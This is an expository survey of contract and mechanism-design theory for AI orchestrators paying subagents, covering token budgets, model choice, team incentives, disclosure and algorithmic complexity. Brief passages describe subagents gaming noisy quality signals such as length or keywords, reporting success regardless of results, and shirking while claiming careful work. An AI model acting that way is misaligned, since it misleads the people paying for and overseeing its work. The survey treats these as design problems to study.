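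They proved that finding the best such contract amounts to finding the best statistical test of whether the answer came from the best model. For the billing repair, the test is whether the repair works. The weak model passes 50% of the time, and the strong model fails 10% of the time. The smallest sufficient bonus is the cost limit divided by one minus the sum of these error rates, or 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25, the same bonus as before. This bonus is still enough if the strong model costs the coder only 0.06.

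In experiments, contracts designed without knowing the seller's costs were only slightly more expensive. For code, payments depended on the models' relative success rates, not on how hard the tasks were. For conversation, where a language model scored the answers, the best contract that never paid less for a higher score had three payment levels: nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one, and more for an exceptional one.

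Some contracts of this kind stop working if the client can cancel at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) considers a client that leaves after the first failure, when it owes the provider nothing. A provider that expects this has no reason to pay for the better model.

### Choosing a token budget

The seller in that scheme chooses only a model. Sreenivas and Larson let it choose a token budget as well, and pay it by a linear contract. In their model, spending *x* tokens produces a result of quality

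q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

*M* is the quality the model approaches with unlimited tokens, and *k* sets how quickly it approaches *M*. Each further token adds less quality than the one before. If each token costs *c*, measured in the same units as quality, and the subagent receives a share α of the value, its payoff is αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx.

One more token is worth αMk·e^(−kx) to the subagent, and it keeps spending until this falls to *c*. The first token is worth αMk, so the subagent does nothing unless its share is above the activation threshold t = c/(Mk). Above that threshold it spends

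x = (1/k) ln(α/t)

tokens and produces quality M(1 − t/α). The orchestrator keeps (1 − α)M(1 − t/α), which equals M(1 + t − α − t/α). Raising the share slightly gives away M for each unit of increase and brings in Mt/α² through better work. These are equal when α = √t, so the orchestrator's best share is the square root of the threshold, and at that share it keeps M(1 − √t)².

Take t = 0.04. The best share is then 0.2:

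| Share | Tokens (multiples of 1/k) | Quality | Subagent's payoff | Orchestrator's payoff | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60M | 0.02M | 0.54M | 0.56M |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.80M | 0.10M | 0.64M | 0.74M |
| 0.4 | 2.30 | 0.90M | 0.27M | 0.54M | 0.81M |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.96M | 0.83M | 0 | 0.83M |

The last row gives the first best, about 0.83M, because a subagent that keeps all the value also bears all the cost and so uses the efficient number of tokens. At the orchestrator's best share, the subagent uses exactly half as many, for any threshold below 1. The orchestrator keeps 0.64M, the subagent gets a rent of about 0.10M, and about another 0.10M is lost because the subagent stops early. The coder's rent in the original billing repair only moved value from one side to the other, but here the orchestrator gives up some valuable work to keep the rent down.

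If the subagent could pay a fee, the orchestrator could charge it 0.83M and give it the entire value of the job without any loss. Sreenivas and Larson show that under limited liability, which rules out such a fee, the best contract is again the plain share.

### The share at which the subagent changes model

Suppose the subagent can choose between two models, one with a higher ceiling and a higher price per token. Its payoff from either model is M(α − t − t ln(α/t)), where M and t are that model's ceiling and threshold. If the stronger model also has the lower threshold, the subagent uses it at every share high enough to make the subagent work at all. Otherwise the weaker model gives the higher payoff at low shares, and the payoffs cross at most once, at a switching share that the orchestrator can find numerically. The switching share is below 1 only if the stronger model would be the better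 choice for someone who paid all the costs and kept all the value. With three models, the subagent may switch from the weakest straight to the strongest as its share rises, and never use the one in between.

The orchestrator finds the best share for each model. If the subagent would use a different model at that share, the orchestrator moves to the nearest share at which the subagent would use the intended one. It then compares the two results.

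Reasoning models spend many tokens before they have any chance of a correct answer. Sreenivas and Larson treat these burn-in tokens as a fixed cost of using the model. This cost does not affect how many further tokens the subagent spends, but it raises the share the subagent needs to take the job. If two models have the same burn-in and the same *k*, burn-in also raises the switching share, because the same number of tokens costs more on the more expensive model.

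For example, one of their pairings is Llama 3.2 with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The smaller model has a fitted ceiling of 50% correct and a token price of 0.005 percentage points of accuracy, which give a threshold of about 0.019. The larger model has a ceiling of 82% and a token price of 0.02 percentage points, which give a threshold of about 0.052. Without burn-in, the subagent would switch to the larger model at a share of about 0.22. With burn-in of 134 tokens for the smaller model and 177 for the larger, it switches at 0.367.

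If the orchestrator could choose the model itself, it would pick the larger one, offer a share of 0.23 and keep about 49 points. But at that share the subagent would use the smaller model. To get the larger model, the orchestrator has to offer 0.367, and it keeps about 45 points. That is still better than the 37 it would keep by offering 0.14 and accepting the smaller model.

### Testing the model on real and simulated subagents

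Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six small models with downloadable weights, using 2,962 MATH problems and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each model answered every question once, and for each token budget they counted the correct answers that fit within it. The curves fitted closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.983 and 0.999. Ceilings ranged from 22% to 92%, and burn-in from 134 to about 1,000 tokens. A model told to finish within 500 tokens might get more answers right within that limit than one answering normally, but the method would not show this.

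They then simulated a subagent with a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and increasingly favors those that have earned the most. In each of 2,000 rounds, the subagent received a random share, chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and earned that share of its accuracy on 16 questions, minus the cost of the tokens.

| Weaker and stronger model | MATH: predicted switch | MATH: learned switch | MMLU-Pro: predicted switch | MMLU-Pro: learned switch |
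| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | Above 1 | Never switched | Above 1 | Never switched |

In all ten pairings where the theory predicted a switch, the learned share was within about 16% of the prediction. In the four pairings with no predicted switch, the learner settled on the model the theory predicted. A simulated orchestrator that tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against an already trained subagent also ended close to its predicted best share.

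This is good evidence that a self-interested subagent can find the predicted choices by trial and error. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves, and in most pairings chose them so that a switch would occur. They also gave the learner the form of the payoff formula. A simpler learner without this help showed similar trends but took longer.

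Language models were less precise in the same role. Three larger models were told the prices, the profit goal and the results of the last 20 rounds. They chose the stronger Llama model more often as the share rose, but two of them used it too often at low shares, and all three bought fewer tokens than would have been best for them.

### Whether the orchestrator can measure quality

All these payments depend on the orchestrator seeing how good the result is. Sreenivas and Larson grade answers against an answer key and don't address how to measure quality without one. An orchestrator with the answer key would have no reason to delegate the question. In practice, orchestrators will have to rely on tests or another model's judgment, and both are sometimes wrong.

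If the tests make random mistakes, the orchestrator must pay more to induce effort. Suppose the tests pass 90% of good repairs and 20% of bad ones. A careful coder then passes 83% of the time and a careless one 55%, so the bonus has to rise from 0.25 to 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36. The expected payment rises from 0.225 to about 0.30. If the tests passed more than about 37% of bad repairs, the expected payment would exceed the 0.4 in value that effort adds, and the orchestrator would do better to pay nothing and accept careless work. Saig and colleagues prove that a buyer can make up for a noisy evaluator by paying more, but in cases like this one the extra payment is not worthwhile.

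Errors in a quality signal do more harm when the subagent can exploit them. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) lists answer length and the presence of certain keywords among the free but noisy signals a buyer might use. A subagent can supply both without running a better model, and paying for length is close to billing by the token. In the extreme case, the bonus depends on the subagent's own report, and it becomes a flat fee because the subagent can always report success.

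Better evaluation often costs more than it saves in payments, so Saig, Garbuz and colleagues propose running an expensive evaluation only after certain results from a cheap one. In an appendix, Sreenivas and Larson work out the simplest case, in which the orchestrator pays the same fixed amount to check every result. This cost doesn't change the subagent's choices or the best share, only whether the orchestrator offers a contract at all. With one model, the orchestrator offers a contract if the check costs no more than M(1 − √t)², which is 0.64M in the example above. An automated test run will usually cost less than this, but a line-by-line review of a small repair may cost more. If checking costs more for better work than for worse, the best share generally changes too.

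## Several subagents in one pipeline

The contracts so far pay one subagent for a result it produced alone. In a pipeline the result depends on several subagents, and the orchestrator may learn only whether the whole pipeline worked. If the billing service still fails after the repair, the searcher may have misread the documentation or the coder may have botched the change, and the orchestrator cannot tell which from the failure alone. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) gives the example of a computer network, in which the sender learns whether its data arrived but not how much effort each router put into forwarding it.

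### Free riding

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies teams whose members' pay can depend only on what they produce together. A member that shirks gets the full benefit of working less but loses only its own share of the value its effort would have added, and the others lose the rest. Economists call this free riding.

Suppose two subagents split their total output equally. Each produces an amount equal to its effort *a* and bears a disutility of a²/2. The marginal output of effort is 1 and its marginal disutility is *a*, so the efficient effort is 1 each, and the total value, output minus disutility, is 2 − 1 = 1. But each subagent receives only half of what it adds, so it chooses an effort of 0.5, and the total value is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

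Holmström proved that no way of dividing a team's whole output gets efficient effort from every member. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*. At the efficient level, a little more effort costs a member as much as it adds to output. A member that cuts its effort slightly therefore saves about as much as output falls, and its pay must fall by at least that much to deter it. Nobody can tell from the output who shirked, so everyone's pay must fall by this amount. In a team of three, total pay would have to fall by three times the drop in output, but if the team divides exactly what it produces, total pay falls only by the drop itself.

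The solution is for someone outside the team to keep part of the output. For example, each member could receive a bonus that more than compensates for its effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. Holmström saw this as a new role for the principal. An orchestrator already fills that role if it keeps whatever it does not pay out, but there is no such outsider when agents from several firms take on a job together and split the proceeds.

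### Two stages that must both succeed

The theorem assumes that members can adjust their effort in small steps. Babaioff and colleagues study a simpler case in which, as in the billing repair, each agent either makes the effort or shirks, and the project either succeeds or fails. An agent's effort makes its subtask more likely to succeed. As with the single coder, the smallest bonus that makes an agent work is its cost of effort divided by its marginal contribution, but this contribution now depends on which other agents are working.

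Suppose the repair needs only a searcher and a coder, and both stages must succeed. Careful work costs each subagent 0.1 and raises its stage's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The repair then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if both work carefully, 0.45 if only one does, and 0.25 if neither does. Careful work by both is the first best, with a total value of 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61.

If the searcher works carefully, the coder's effort adds 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36, so the coder needs a bonus of 0.1 / 0.36, or about 0.278. The searcher needs the same bonus. If the orchestrator pays both, it keeps 0.81 × (1 − 0.556) = 0.36, compared with 0.25 if it pays nobody. If it pays only one, it keeps even less, 0.225, because that subagent's effort adds only 0.2 and so requires a bonus of 0.5.

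With both bonuses at 0.278, the payoffs are as follows.

| Who works carefully | Chance of success | Careful subagent's payoff | Careless subagent's payoff | Orchestrator's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.125 | | 0.36 |
| One | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.25 | | 0.069 | 0.11 |

A careless subagent paired with a careful one earns 0.125 on average from the other's work, so careful work must earn it at least that much, net of effort. The coder earned the same rent when it worked alone. Its bonus is higher in the pipeline because its effort is wasted whenever the searcher fails, but it collects the bonus less often, so its expected pay is still 0.225.

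Each further stage of this kind therefore adds 0.225 to the expected payments and lowers the chance of success. With three stages, the orchestrator would keep 0.729 − 0.675 = 0.054 if it paid everyone and 0.125 if it paid nobody. Careful work by all three would still be worth 0.429 after costs, but the orchestrator would pay for it only if a success were worth more than about 1.12.

### Mutual shirking

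The bonus of 0.278 makes careful work worthwhile for the coder only if the searcher also works carefully, and vice versa. If the searcher shirks, the coder's effort raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.45. That adds 0.278 × 0.2, or about 0.056, to the coder's expected pay, which is less than the effort costs.

Mutual shirking is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither subagent gains by changing only its own choice. Careful work by both is another equilibrium, in which both would earn more, but neither can bring it about alone. The orchestrator does much worse when both shirk, since it keeps 0.11 and would have kept 0.25 by paying nobody.

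A somewhat higher bonus makes careful work less risky. At 0.3, the coder works carefully if it thinks the searcher is at least 83% likely to do so. But the orchestrator can't raise the bonus much further, because if it pays each subagent more than about 0.346, it keeps less than 0.25 even when both work carefully. At that bonus, each subagent still has to think the other is at least 56% likely to work carefully, so the plan succeeds only if the subagents start with some confidence in each other.

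The orchestrator can instead make sure that careful work by both is the only equilibrium. Winter (2004), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, worked out the smallest bonuses that do this when every agent can see the others' bonuses. The orchestrator offers one subagent just over 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, which makes it work even if the other shirks. The other subagent then knows that its partner will work, so it needs only just over 0.278. The orchestrator keeps 0.81 × (1 − 0.778) = 0.18, which is less than the 0.25 it gets by paying nobody.

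Guaranteeing that the subagents settle on the good equilibrium therefore costs too much on this project. If the orchestrator trusts them to settle on it without a guarantee, it should pay for effort whenever a success is worth more than about 0.80. If it insists on a guarantee, it should pay for effort only when a success is worth more than about 1.13.

Winter's title refers to the unequal pay of the two subagents, whose work is equally hard and equally important. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives short proofs for larger teams whose members need each other. The orchestrator puts the subagents in some order and pays each one enough that it would choose to work if all those before it worked and all those after it shirked. In the three-stage pipeline, the bonuses would be 1, 0.556 and 0.309, which add up to far more than the project is worth.

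### Cheaper ways to coordinate

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, found that a principal can guarantee effort with a smaller expected total bonus if it makes its offers in private. Suppose the orchestrator tosses a coin to decide whether the searcher gets a high bonus of 0.5 or a low one of 0.278. The coder knows about the toss, but only the searcher learns the result. The coder knows that the searcher will work at least half the time, so its own effort adds at least 0.28 on average and it needs a bonus of 0.357. Because the coder is now sure to work, the searcher works even when it gets the low bonus. The expected total bonus is 0.746, down from 0.778.

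The saving arises because the first increase in a subagent's confidence that the other will work lowers its bonus the most. Telling the coder that the searcher is 50% likely to work lowers the coder's bonus from 0.5 to 0.357, while raising the probability from 50% to 100% lowers it by only another 0.08. Partly reassuring both subagents therefore lowers the total bonus more than fully reassuring one. Halac and colleagues show that the best scheme of this kind leaves equally skilled workers equally unsure of their place in the order and offers them nearly equal bonuses, here about 0.357 each. The orchestrator then keeps 0.23, which is closer to 0.25 but still below it.

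Halac and colleagues show that this scheme saves nothing if workers can prove their terms to one another. Subagents that work in separate conversations and report only to the orchestrator can't compare offers unless the orchestrator lets them, but agents from different firms might be able to.

The subagents can also coordinate if one can see whether the other worked. Suppose the coder starts after the searcher and can see how carefully the searcher read. The coder will work if the searcher did, and shirk otherwise. If the searcher shirks, the chance of success now falls from 0.81 to 0.25, so a bonus of 0.1 / 0.56, or about 0.179, is enough to get the searcher to work. The coder still needs 0.278, and the orchestrator keeps 0.44, more than in any of the arrangements above. But the coder has to see the effort itself, because a searcher that shirked can still claim to have read everything.

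If the orchestrator could see every agent's effort, it could prevent mutual shirking without rewarding identical agents differently. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey that compares Western and Russian work on incentives, describes a scheme that does this by making effort each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The bonuses can be arbitrarily small, but each agent's reward depends on the others' observed actions. Rewarding each agent for its own stage's result would also prevent mutual shirking, if the orchestrator can judge the stages separately.

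Much of the literature sets aside the question of which equilibrium the agents will play. Babaioff and colleagues assume that the principal can choose its preferred equilibrium and suggest it to the agents. This is reasonable up to a point, because in the two-stage pipeline neither subagent gains by ignoring the suggestion alone, and the two would not gain by ignoring it together. An orchestrator can easily put the suggestion in both prompts, but each subagent may not expect the other to follow it.

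An orchestrator that rewards its own subagents with points can avoid most of this, because it can freely award more points. It could offer each subagent 0.6 points for a successful repair. A subagent whose partner shirks would then gain 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 points by working, which more than makes up for the effort, so careful work is best for it whether or not its partner shirks.

### Bonuses that change other subagents' effort

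In these examples, a larger bonus for the searcher affects the coder only if it makes the searcher switch from careless to careful work. When effort is graded, as with a token budget, the effects are more gradual. If the searcher reads more, each extra test by the coder becomes more valuable, because testing a repair based on a misreading is wasted work. The coder may then run more tests, even though its own bonus has not changed.

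Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, worked out how to set bonuses when such effects matter. An agent's pay should grow with its productivity, meaning how much a little more of its effort adds to the team's output, and with its centrality. Centrality measures how much output rises in total when the agent gets a stronger incentive, including the extra effort this draws from the others. A subagent can therefore lose out when its work becomes more useful to a colleague's, because the principal may move the incentive pay to the more central of the two. The paper assumes that the agents settle on the principal's preferred equilibrium.

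### Subagents that can replace each other

The stages of a pipeline are complements, meaning that each subagent's effort adds more when the others work carefully. Two coders given the same repair are substitutes if the orchestrator uses whichever version passes, because each one's effort adds less when the other works carefully. For example, if the orchestrator can recognize a good repair and the coders fail independently, the repair might succeed with probability 0.99 if both work carefully, 0.95 if one does and 0.75 if neither does.

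| | Effort adds, if the other shirks | Effort adds, if the other works | Bonus needed, if the other shirks | Bonus needed, if the other works |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Searcher and coder, both needed | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| Two coders, either is enough | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

To get careful work from both coders, the orchestrator would have to pay each 2.5, more than the 1 that a success is worth. Paying just one coder 0.5 to be careful leaves the orchestrator 0.475. It does best by paying neither, which leaves it 0.75. Hiring a single coder and paying it to be careful would leave 0.675, so the orchestrator does better with two careless attempts than with one careful one. This result depends heavily on the coders failing independently, and two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake. The calculation also treats a careless attempt as free.

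In the two-stage pipeline, where the subagents are complements, the orchestrator goes from paying neither to paying both once a success is worth 0.80. With two coders, which are substitutes, it starts paying one when a success is worth about 2.4 and pays both only when it is worth about 112. The second coder's careful work would add more value than it costs from 2.5 upward, so between 2.5 and about 112 the orchestrator does without worthwhile effort to avoid paying for it.

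*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) uses a starker example from *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022). Two agents each have a cost of 0.25 for working. The project succeeds with probability 0.75 if both work, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. One agent working alone needs a share of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 of the project's value, which leaves the principal an expected 0.25. If both are to work, each raises the probability of success by only 0.25 and so needs a share of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, which means the principal would have to promise twice the project's value. The best contract therefore pays only one agent. With two subagents, the orchestrator can compare the possible teams by hand, but the number of teams doubles with each subagent it adds.

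Mutual shirking isn't a problem when subagents' efforts are substitutes. Each subagent's effort adds most when the others shirk, so a bonus large enough to motivate a subagent when the others work is also large enough when they shirk. Hatakeyama proves that a principal that wants all its substitutable agents to work can guarantee this at no extra cost.

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, extend this advantage to agents that learn by trial and error and may never settle on fixed choices. When the agents' efforts are substitutes, they show how to convert a contract with one good equilibrium into one that gives the principal at least a constant fraction of the original payoff, whatever pattern of choices the learning produces. They also show that no such guarantee is possible for a slightly broader class of teams.

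An orchestrator with two coders could also make them compete, for example by paying a prize for the better repair. Holmström found that competition helps only when one agent's result carries information about the conditions the other faced. If misleading documentation would hinder both coders, one coder's success makes it more likely that the other failed because it shirked, and the orchestrator can use this by basing pay on the comparison. If their difficulties are unrelated, the comparison only adds noise.

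### How much to tell the team

An orchestrator often knows things about a task that its subagents do not, such as how hard it is or which stage is most likely to go wrong. Sharing this information affects how hard they work. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares full disclosure with the best possible policy. In its model, the principal knows the state of the task, and the agents know only how likely each state is. The principal announces in advance what it will reveal to all of them in each state and what share of the value each agent will get. The shares can depend on what the principal reveals but not directly on the state, because otherwise an agent could work out the state from its share.

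An example with one coder shows both sides of the choice. Suppose a careful coder succeeds on 90% of repairs of either kind. Half of the repairs are delicate, and a careless coder succeeds on 30% of them. The rest are routine, and a careless coder succeeds on 70%. A coder that does not know which kind it has expects careful work to raise its chance of success by 0.4, so a bonus of 0.25 is enough, and the orchestrator keeps 0.675. If the orchestrator reveals the kind and still wants careful work every time, it has to pay a bonus of 0.167 on delicate repairs and 0.5 on routine ones. It then keeps only 0.6 on average, because the extra pay on routine repairs outweighs the saving on delicate ones. But it can now also pay nothing on routine repairs and accept careless work there, which leaves it 0.7 on those and 0.75 on the delicate ones, or 0.725 on average.

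Disclosure makes it more expensive to get effort from the same subagents every time, but it lets the orchestrator drop a subagent whose effort matters little on a given task. Whether the orchestrator can do without one depends on whether the subagents are substitutes or complements.

For substitutes, Dütting and colleagues prove that full disclosure gives the principal at least three quarters of what the best policy would, however many agents there are. They first show that it is enough to compare full disclosure with telling the agents nothing. Suppose a subagent that has been told nothing will work for a share *s*, because its effort adds *d* on average. On a particular task its effort adds only a fraction *t* of *d*, so once it knows this, it needs a share of *s/t*. Suppose also that the orchestrator keeps this subagent on the team with probability *t* and drops it otherwise.

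- The expected share is t × s/t = s, the same as before.
- The expected loss is the subagent's contribution, td, times the probability of dropping it, 1 − t. This is t(1 − t)d, which is never more than d/4.
- The remaining subagents become cheaper, if anything, because a substitute's effort adds more when a colleague leaves.

A subagent whose effort adds more than usual can stay for the same share or less. When the subagents are substitutes, their contributions *d* add up to no more than the team's chance of success, so the total loss is at most a quarter of that chance. The actual proof uses a fixed rule instead of a random choice to decide which subagents to drop.

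Disclosure comes close to losing a full quarter only in large teams where a different agent matters most in each state. In the examples Dütting and colleagues use to show this, the factor is about 1.04 with two agents and 1.25 with ten. For a single agent, the worst case is 9/8.

For complements, they prove that the factor has no upper limit, even with two agents. A simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose careful work costs the searcher and the coder 0.4 each, and the project always succeeds if both work and always fails if neither does. On half of the tasks, the project succeeds a third of the time if only the searcher works and never if only the coder works. On the other half, the roles are reversed.

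If the orchestrator reveals which kind of task it is, the searcher's effort on the first kind adds 1 to the probability of success and the coder's adds 2/3. They need shares of 0.4 and 0.6 to work, which use up the whole value. Using only one subagent does not help, because it would succeed at most a third of the time, which is worth less than the cost of its effort. The orchestrator keeps nothing on either kind of task. If it reveals nothing, each subagent expects its effort to add 5/6 and works for a share of 0.48, so the orchestrator keeps 0.04.

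In the example that Dütting and colleagues give, full disclosure is infinitely worse than silence, but only because the orchestrator keeps so little to begin with. It gains only about 0.1% of the project's value by staying silent. Their result rules out a general guarantee for pipelines, but it does not show that disclosure usually loses the orchestrator much. In a two-stage repair where one stage is delicate and the other routine, the orchestrator can gain by telling the subagents which is which, even though the stages are complements. Suppose a careless subagent succeeds 30% of the time at the delicate stage and 70% at the routine one, and each subagent is equally likely to get either. The orchestrator keeps 0.36 if it says nothing, and 0.48 if it reveals the delicate stage and pays only for careful work there.

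The bound for substitutes holds only when each agent either makes the effort or does not. If even one agent can choose among many levels of effort, the worst-case loss from full disclosure grows in proportion to the number of levels. Both results assume that the agents settle on the equilibrium the principal likes best, and that the principal tells all of them the same thing. The model also leaves out the most common reason to tell a subagent about its task, which is that the information can help it do better work with the same effort. For example, a coder can do better work if it knows which case failed.

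## How hard it is to compute the best team contract

An orchestrator with *n* subagents has 2ⁿ possible teams to choose from. If it pays each member of a team S the cheapest sufficient bonus, which is the member's cost divided by its marginal contribution, the orchestrator's payoff is

g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ / fᵢ(S)) × f(S).

Here f(S) is the chance of success when the members of S work carefully and everyone else shirks, cᵢ is subagent *i*'s cost of effort, fᵢ(S) is its marginal contribution, and the sum runs over the members of S. A success is worth 1. If the subagents settle on the equilibrium the orchestrator prefers, designing the best contract means finding the team with the highest g(S).

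### Queries, hardness and approximation schemes

With a hundred subagents, a full list of f(S) would have about 10³⁰ entries. Computer scientists therefore study algorithms that can access f only through certain queries. In a value query, the algorithm submits a team and gets back its chance of success. In a demand query, it submits a price for each subagent and gets back the team with the highest f(S) minus total price. This is the team the orchestrator would choose if it could buy careful work at those prices instead of having to induce it. As Feldman explains, a few demand queries can always replace a value query, but for many kinds of f, a few value queries cannot replace a demand query.

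A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers are quick to check, such as filling in a very large sudoku. An algorithm is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture called P ≠ NP.

A fast algorithm may still get close to the best answer. Its approximation factor is how many times better the best contract can be than the one it finds. An approximation scheme gets within any chosen percentage of the best, but takes longer as the percentage shrinks. Schemes come in three grades:

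- In a fully polynomial scheme, halving the error multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor.
- In an efficient scheme, a smaller error can multiply the time by a huge number, but that number does not depend on how many subagents there are.
- In an ordinary scheme, the time may grow as n^(1/error), so an error of 1% could take n¹⁰⁰ steps.

### Fixed contributions

The simplest f is additive, where each subagent's effort adds the same amount whoever else is working. Each subagent's bonus then doesn't depend on the rest of the team, but finding the best team is still NP-hard.

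Suppose five subagents' efforts add 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35 to the chance of success, and the cost of each effort is the square of what it adds. Each subagent then needs a share of the reward equal to its own contribution. A team that adds *x* in total takes a share of *x*, and the orchestrator keeps (1 − x)x. This is highest, at 0.25, when *x* is 0.5, which the subagents adding 0.15 and 0.35 reach together. To find the best team, the orchestrator must therefore find contributions that add up to half of the total. In general this is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard, and *Multi-Agent Contracts* uses this construction to prove that the contract problem is NP-hard too.

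Very little money depends on the hard part. If the closest team adds 0.49 instead of 0.5, the orchestrator keeps 0.2499 instead of 0.25. The same paper gives a fully polynomial scheme that gives up this kind of precision:

1. Guess the largest contribution *b* of any member of the best team. There are only *n* candidates, so the algorithm tries them all.
2. Round every contribution down to a multiple of εb/n, where ε is the error the orchestrator accepts.
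3. Go through the subagents one by one, keeping a table of the smallest total share that reaches each rounded total. Each subagent either stays out, which leaves an entry unchanged, or joins, which adds its contribution and its share to an earlier entry.
4. Work out the orchestrator's payoff for every entry and take the best.

This technique, dynamic programming, works because two teams with the same rounded total are interchangeable from then on, so the algorithm can discard the more expensive one. Rounding loses less than εb/n per member, or less than εb in total, and *b* is at most the best team's chance of success. For a hundred subagents and an error of 1%, the tables together have about ten billion entries, which an ordinary computer can fill.

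### Square-root prices for substitutes

When subagents are substitutes, each one's marginal contribution never grows as others join, so f is called submodular. The table no longer works because each subagent's bonus now depends on the whole team, so adding a subagent can make a cheap team expensive.

The authors of *Multi-Agent Contracts* found a way around this by giving each subagent an artificial price, proportional to the square root of its cost. A recent version of the method works as follows:

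1. Choose a scale *x*, a guess related to the best team's chance of success.
2. Set the price of subagent *i* at √(cᵢx) and use a demand query to find the best team at these prices.
3. Drop members one at a time until the team's chance of success is as close as possible to x/2.
4. Repeat for a range of scales, and also try each subagent alone. Keep whichever team has the highest payoff.

The square root in the prices limits the bonuses. Each member of the demanded team contributes at least its price, since otherwise the team would be better without it. Its bonus is therefore at most cᵢ/√(cᵢx), which equals its price divided by *x* and so is at most its contribution divided by *x*. For substitutes, the members' marginal contributions sum to at most f(S), so the bonuses sum to at most f(S)/x. Dropping members only raises the contributions of those who stay, so the same bound holds for a smaller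 team. When f(S) is about x/2, the bonuses total at most about half the value, and the orchestrator keeps at least about x/4.

The prices must also not rule out every good team. Let F be the best team's chance of success. Because its bonuses add up to less than 1, the square roots of its members' costs add up to at most √F. If *x* is half of F, the best team's total price is at most √(F × F/2), or 0.71F. The demanded team's chance of success minus its total price must be at least as high as the best team's, so it succeeds with probability at least 0.29F, which is more than the x/2 = 0.25F needed. When no single subagent matters much, the orchestrator therefore keeps about F/8 or more. The fourth step, trying each subagent alone, covers cases where one subagent matters a lot.

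Suppose twenty searchers look for one crucial page. Each careful searcher finds it with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a careless one never finds it. Being careful costs a searcher 0.002. At a scale of 0.5, each price is about 0.032, and the demand query returns eleven searchers. Dropping searchers until the chance of success is near 0.25 leaves three.

| Searchers paid | Chance of success | Share for each | Total share | Orchestrator's payoff |
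| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 11 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.631 | 0.253 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.038 | 0.263 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.251 |

The best team has seven searchers, but the method picks three, which give 65% of the best payoff. An orchestrator that calculated its payoff each time it dropped a searcher would have found the best team before reaching three, with almost no extra computation.

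### From 258 to 2.311

The original method guaranteed the orchestrator a payoff within a factor of 258 of the best, or only 0.4% of it, using both kinds of query, and within a factor of 642.7 using value queries alone. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, September 2026) cut these factors to 3.287 and 6.128 respectively. Its analysis takes into account the best team's total share as well as its chance of success. This share is not known in advance, so the algorithm tries every cut-off that could separate the ordinary subagents from one that takes most of the pay. For a hundred subagents, getting within 0.1 of the factor 3.287 takes at most about 32,000 demand queries.

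With value queries alone, a greedy procedure finds a team that is only approximately the best at the given prices. The algorithm then removes any member that contributes less than its price, which restores the bound on the bonuses but weakens the guarantee.

The concurrent paper on transparency by Dütting and colleagues lowered the factor further, to 2.311 with value queries alone, which guarantees 43% of the best payoff. Their algorithm adds subagents in order of contribution per square root of cost, up to a cap, then prunes the team, refills it, and repeats. Since full disclosure reduces the payoff by at most a quarter when subagents are substitutes, they also get a factor of 3.081 for jointly choosing the contract and what to tell the team. Their result also covers projects that sometimes succeed with no effort, such as the billing repair, whereas most of the other results assume that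 a project always fails if every subagent shirks.

The 2.311 algorithm is fast only in theory. It first tries every combination of "large" subagents, and with the constants in the proof, a subagent counts as large if it would need a share above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵⁴ when working alone. For any realistic team, the algorithm therefore tries every combination of subagents whose effort has a nonzero cost. The proof is not designed to give small constants, and a practical version may well exist, but for now the 6.128 algorithm is the one an orchestrator could run.

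No fast algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best payoff. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) proves that with value queries, no fast algorithm can guarantee 70% of the best payoff unless P = NP. *Multi-Agent Contracts* proves that even with demand queries as well, no algorithm that makes a reasonable number of queries can guarantee a payoff within a factor of less than about 1.03 of the best. Its proof hides a group of good subagents that such an algorithm cannot find.

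### Special kinds of substitutes

Some kinds of substitutes allow much better guarantees. Suppose an orchestrator has several subagents searching the documentation and several searching the issue tracker, and can use only the best two reports from each group. The team's value is then the sum of the values of those reports, which is a simple example of a weighted matroid rank function. A matroid is a rule, subject to certain consistency conditions, that determines which sets of subagents contain no redundant member.

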